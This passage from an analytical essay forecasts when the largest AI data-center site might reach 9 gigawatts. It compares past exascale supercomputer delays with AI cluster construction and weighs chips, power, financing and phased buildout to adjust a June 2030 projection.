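Premise 2 is about half true. Late chips and missing parts can delay any project, but some of the exascale delay came from a choice about how much money and power to use. In *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, Kogge and Dally (2022) calculated that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit could have sustained an exaflop in 2018 on about 67 megawatts, the power their 2008 design would have needed. Scaling up Summit's hardware cost of roughly $200 million puts the larger machine at about $1.3 billion. That was far too much for a DOE laboratory, but less than a fifth of the hardware cost of Colossus, the leading AI cluster of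 March 2025.

Premise 3 is the weakest. No company has promised a 9-gigawatt cluster in June 2030. That figure comes from extending a growth curve, so its closest counterpart is the TOP500 trend line, which pointed to an exaflop in 2019 and had an overrun ratio of 1.3. The steeper line drawn in June 2013 had a ratio of about 1.8. Both projections were too early because growth slowed, whereas Aurora missed its dates because particular chips were late. A forecaster needs a different correction for each of these problems.

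### Where AI clusters resemble exascale machines

Premise 4 depends on how closely the two kinds of project match. Both rely on chips not yet in production. Better chips supply about half of the growth in AI performance, so a cluster on the 2030 trend needs processors that nobody makes today. But a company whose new chip is late can fill its building with the previous generation. It would then reach its planned power capacity on time but not its planned FLOP/s, whereas a laboratory with a fixed budget and power supply had to wait. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) also points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design their own AI chips, so one supplier's failure would not stop every project. Late chips should therefore cause shorter delays in AI than they did at Argonne.

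Power is likely to cause longer delays. Each new generation of chips brought exascale designers closer to the computing per watt they needed. An AI developer needs a grid connection, a power plant or a pipeline, and waiting does not make those easier to get. Dongarra and colleagues observe that a company can design and build a huge data center in months, while new power generation and transmission take much longer. A site's power limit is therefore often fixed years before its hardware is chosen. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the largest American power plants, of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, have historically taken two to six years to build. A 9-gigawatt site would need at least nine plants of that size.

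Being the first of its size is less of a problem for an AI campus than for an exascale machine, because the campus grows by adding similar buildings. Each building at Stargate Abilene draws about 150 megawatts, so reaching 9 gigawatts would take about 60 buildings of that size. Builders can correct mistakes from early buildings in later ones. This should shorten construction delays, but it does little for the power supply, because no existing industrial site uses several gigawatts.

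Sponsors of both exascale machines and AI clusters have used announcements to rally support. Simon told Bashor that the planners had not originally wanted to call their initiative "exascale". Ray Orbach, who then ran DOE's Office of Science, thought the name would help Congress understand and support the initiative. Simon complained that the name turned a research programme into a race to a fixed number, and that people would count the programme as a failure if no machine reached it.

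AI developers have more commercial reasons to announce early. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, they often announce several projects at once and see which can get permits and power first. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counted 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 that had not begun construction. Such projects make the average delay look longer. But if a developer announces four sites intending to build one, it abandons the other three, and no customer is waiting for them. DOE, by contrast, intended to build every exascale machine it announced.

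The remaining similarity is the gap between installing hardware and doing useful work with it, which lasted 19 months at Aurora. Outsiders can rarely see this gap at an AI site. In April 2026 a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts of computing equipment was operational at Abilene. *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch AI then moved its date for 600 megawatts of total power from 1 April to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Without that post, the site would have looked closer to schedule than it was. The gap adds to delays in both fields, but the AI record probably understates it.

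### Where they differ

DOE had a fixed budget, whereas AI companies raise theirs when demand rises. Brandon Williams, who heads the US nuclear weapons agency, called all US government spending on AI "a rounding error" beside industry's, according to GovCIO's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*. Companies can use their larger budgets to get around a delay, for instance by paying for gas turbines while a site waits for a grid connection. This shortens delays as long as demand is strong. But if demand fell, a company could stop building altogether, so very long delays are also more likely than they were for DOE.

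Williams also said that the government could no longer keep to a procurement cycle of five to seven years. That cycle lengthened exascale's delays, whereas AI companies add capacity every few months. Faster purchasing means machines are fewer months late, but it does not make the promised dates more reliable. When the Department of Energy tried to copy the AI companies with Lux, the machine came much sooner after its announcement than Frontier had, but it was still late.

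Competition between buyers shortens delays to industry-wide AI milestones, because only one company has to be on time. DOE was the only American buyer of exascale machines, so each of its delays moved the national date. Rivals don't affect a forecast for one named site, except by competing for the same turbines, transformers and electricians.

For most of the programme, the laboratories' buildings limited exascale machines to 20 or 30 megawatts. AI campuses are not bound by the laboratories' space and power limits, as Lockwood emphasises in *CLSAC talk track* by comparing satellite images of the two. Simon estimated that all the machines on the TOP500 together draw about a gigawatt, counting storage and buildings. Colossus 2 alone now draws more. The higher limits have kept delays short so far, but 9 gigawatts is still several times the power of the largest site under construction.

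An exascale machine also had to pass its test all at once, so even a nearly complete one could miss the milestone entirely. AI sites open in phases, so a late one can still be doing most of its planned work. By Epoch AI's estimates, Abilene had a quarter of its computing power in December 2025, half in May 2026 and all of it by November. The four-month slip in its final date affected only the last two buildings. Measuring an AI site's delay by its completion date therefore exaggerates what its owner has lost.

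Premise 4 holds for power but not for chips, money or construction. A large AI site that already has its electricity should therefore slip less than an exascale machine did, but one that still needs a pipeline or a power plant could easily slip more.

### Adjusting a 2030 projection

The data behind the 9-gigawatt projection end with Colossus in March 2025, so the forecast for June 2030 covers 63 months. Multiplying that period by an overrun ratio and counting from March 2025 gives an adjusted date. Someone who adopts the projection now should multiply only the 42.5 months that remained at the end of November 2026.

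| Overrun ratio | Exascale forecast it comes from | Date, counted from March 2025 | Date, counted from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | DOE's 2014 plan | December 2029 | February 2030 |
| 1.4 | DOE's 2009 goal | July 2032 | November 2031 |
| 1.9 | Aurora's 2019 contract, to the last blade | March 2035 | August 2033 |

The dates counted from March 2025 leave out the 20 months of evidence since then. The same projection put the leading system at 1 gigawatt in June 2027, but Amazon's New Carlisle site passed that size in March 2026, after 12 months instead of 27, a ratio of 0.4. Applying that ratio to the 2030 system would give 9 gigawatts in July 2027, when no site under construction will be close to that size. A ratio taken from one milestone, whether exascale's 1.4 or New Carlisle's 0.4, can be badly wrong for the next.

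Delays at AI sites give earlier dates than the exascale delays do. Most large AI sites that have met their milestones did so within four months of the forecast, and the expected completion of Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin has slipped by eight months. Adding zero to eight months to the projected date of June 2030 gives a range of June 2030 to February 2031.

That range is probably too narrow, because delays tend to grow with the length of a forecast. The forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin, one of the few long ones, has gone from 22 months to 30, a ratio of 1.4, which matches that of DOE's 2009 goal. But this ratio applies to construction time, and nobody has started building the projected site. If construction is planned to take three years, a ratio of 1.4 adds 14 months and moves completion from June 2030 to August 2031. Knuhtsen and colleagues warn that more than four years can pass between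 buying land and delivering a data center, so a developer aiming for June 2030 would ideally have the land already.

The AI range, June 2030 to August 2031, deserves more weight than the exascale range. It is based on the same companies, equipment and permitting rules as the sites in question, and it reflects the companies' ability to open sites in phases and spend more money to resolve problems. The exascale ratios are more useful for a plan that has no site, funding or power supply, which was roughly DOE's position in 2009.

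However, neither set of corrections quite fits a trend, because the growth curve already includes ordinary delays, and adding a further delay would count them twice. It is better to correct a trend by asking whether its growth rate will last.

### Was exascale a fair sample?

One objection is that the exascale record comes from a single American programme with unusual problems. Other countries' records are mixed. In TOP500's *Hyperion Updates Exascale Development in US, China, Japan and Europe*, the analyst Bob Sorensen expected the machine China had planned for 2020 to be one or two years late. He later told The Next Platform that, unofficially, Sunway OceanLight had been running since March 2021. If so, and if it sustained an exaflop from the start, China took 63 months against a planned 60, a ratio of 1.05.

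Japan's research institute RIKEN had hoped to have the first exascale-class machine running by about the second quarter of 2020. The Next Platform's *Exascale Might Prove To Be More Than A Grand Challenge* reported that this would slip to 2021 or 2022. The machine, Fugaku, was running in 2020 as hoped, but at 442 petaflops on HPL, less than half an exaflop. Japan's shortfall in speed and the delay of perhaps a year to Germany's JUPITER support the view that exascale was harder than planners expected, but they do not support 1.4 as a general constant.

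A related objection is that people remember exascale because it was late. Anyone looking for a cautionary precedent will find it before finding Theta, the small Argonne machine that arrived early. Simon told Bashor that someone predicting in 1992 when the first teraflop machine would arrive would have had a good chance of being right. The petaflop then set the trend that exascale broke. The TOP500 therefore covers three milestones, each a thousandfold increase in performance, and only exascale was clearly late.

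Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how much the choice of precedent matters. If a forecaster assigns a one-in-three chance to a ratio of 1.4 and otherwise expects no overrun, the average ratio is 1.13. Over 63 months, that is an average delay of about eight months, compared with 25 if exascale is the only precedent.

The best objection is that exascale is a relevant precedent, but the missed date is the wrong lesson to draw from it. DOE reached exascale in 2022, four years late, but the slower growth of the TOP500 has continued. The equivalent risk for AI clusters is that the record site's power keeps growing, but more slowly. Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026, and 9 gigawatts of total power corresponds to about 6,900 megawatts of IT power. The table shows when the record would reach that level at different growth rates, the last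 of which is only an illustration.

| Yearly growth in the record | Basis | 9 gigawatts reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | Record sites from August 2024 to June 2026 | December 2028 |
| 1.5 times | Sites planned for 2027 and 2028 | February 2031 |
| 1.2 times | An assumed slowdown | April 2036 |

The earliest of these dates is very unlikely, since the largest site expected by May 2028 would have only a third of the power required. If growth returned to 2.3 times a year from there, the record for site power would reach 9 gigawatts in September 2029. A reasonable range is therefore late 2029 to early 2031, with June 2030 near the middle. On present evidence, the projection doesn't need the two-year correction that exascale's 1.4 implies. But the slow case is five years later than the planned-sites case, so the main risk is that growth slows further.

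Growth in power use can slow abruptly, as it did for supercomputers. The leading machine's power draw grew by 50 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, the same rate as now planned for AI sites, and then by only about 2 percent a year until 2022. At 2 percent a year, the record AI site would take about 85 years to reach 9 gigawatts.

### What could slow AI in the same way

Before 2013 the laboratories grew quickly by using up the spare power in their buildings. AI companies may be using up a financial reserve in the same way. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Until then, the companies as a group could expand by spending a larger share of what they earned. After that, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or earn more.

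In an August 2026 study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But the 2030 system would need $200 billion for hardware and about $90 billion for buildings, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That total of about $290 billion is far more than the roughly $180 billion that Microsoft and Amazon together planned to spend across all their sites in 2025.

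OpenAI already expects its computing power to grow more slowly after about 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the company's own spending forecasts, in which growth stays close to the historical rate until then. A site meant to open in 2030 would open during the slower period.

Epoch AI has also published a correction specific to AI, estimating that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because progressively larger projects need new data centers, then power plants, then chip factories. This correction would move OpenAI's first trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware from about 2030 to about 2035. Counted from 2025, the wait would roughly double, a higher ratio than any of the exascale ratios in the adjustment above.

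A five-year delay depends on investors funding each step only after seeing the returns from the last. OpenAI had about $15 billion of hardware in 2025, so it needed a 67-fold increase. The longer lead time adds less than two years if it counts only once. The delay reaches five years only if waiting for returns makes each yearly step take about four months longer than the one before. Companies have not waited like this. Meta, for example, was working on its Hyperion site by December 2024, ten months before the first chips were running at Prometheus. Epoch AI also acknowledges that builders can sometimes shorten lead times dramatically, as when the first phase of Colossus took 122 days. Five years is therefore better seen as a pessimistic case, which would become more likely if lenders started to demand proof of returns.

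A slowdown caused by limited power would most closely resemble the exascale slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* considers a 2-gigawatt system in 2028 feasible. If the leading system reached 2 gigawatts in June 2028, as projected, and its power then stayed at that level, its speed could grow only as fast as computing per watt, which has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the system would reach the speed projected for June 2030 at about the end of 2034. Counted from March 2025, that would take 1.9 times as long as projected, the same ratio as Aurora's, but the cause would be limited power rather than any one late component.

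AI companies can get around such a ceiling by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have reportedly done. The laboratories could not do this because HPL requires one tightly connected machine. If the obstacle is getting 9 gigawatts to a single campus, the industry could miss the projected date for that campus and still have the computing power on time. Dividing the work between sites would not help with a nationwide shortage of turbines, transformers or generating capacity.
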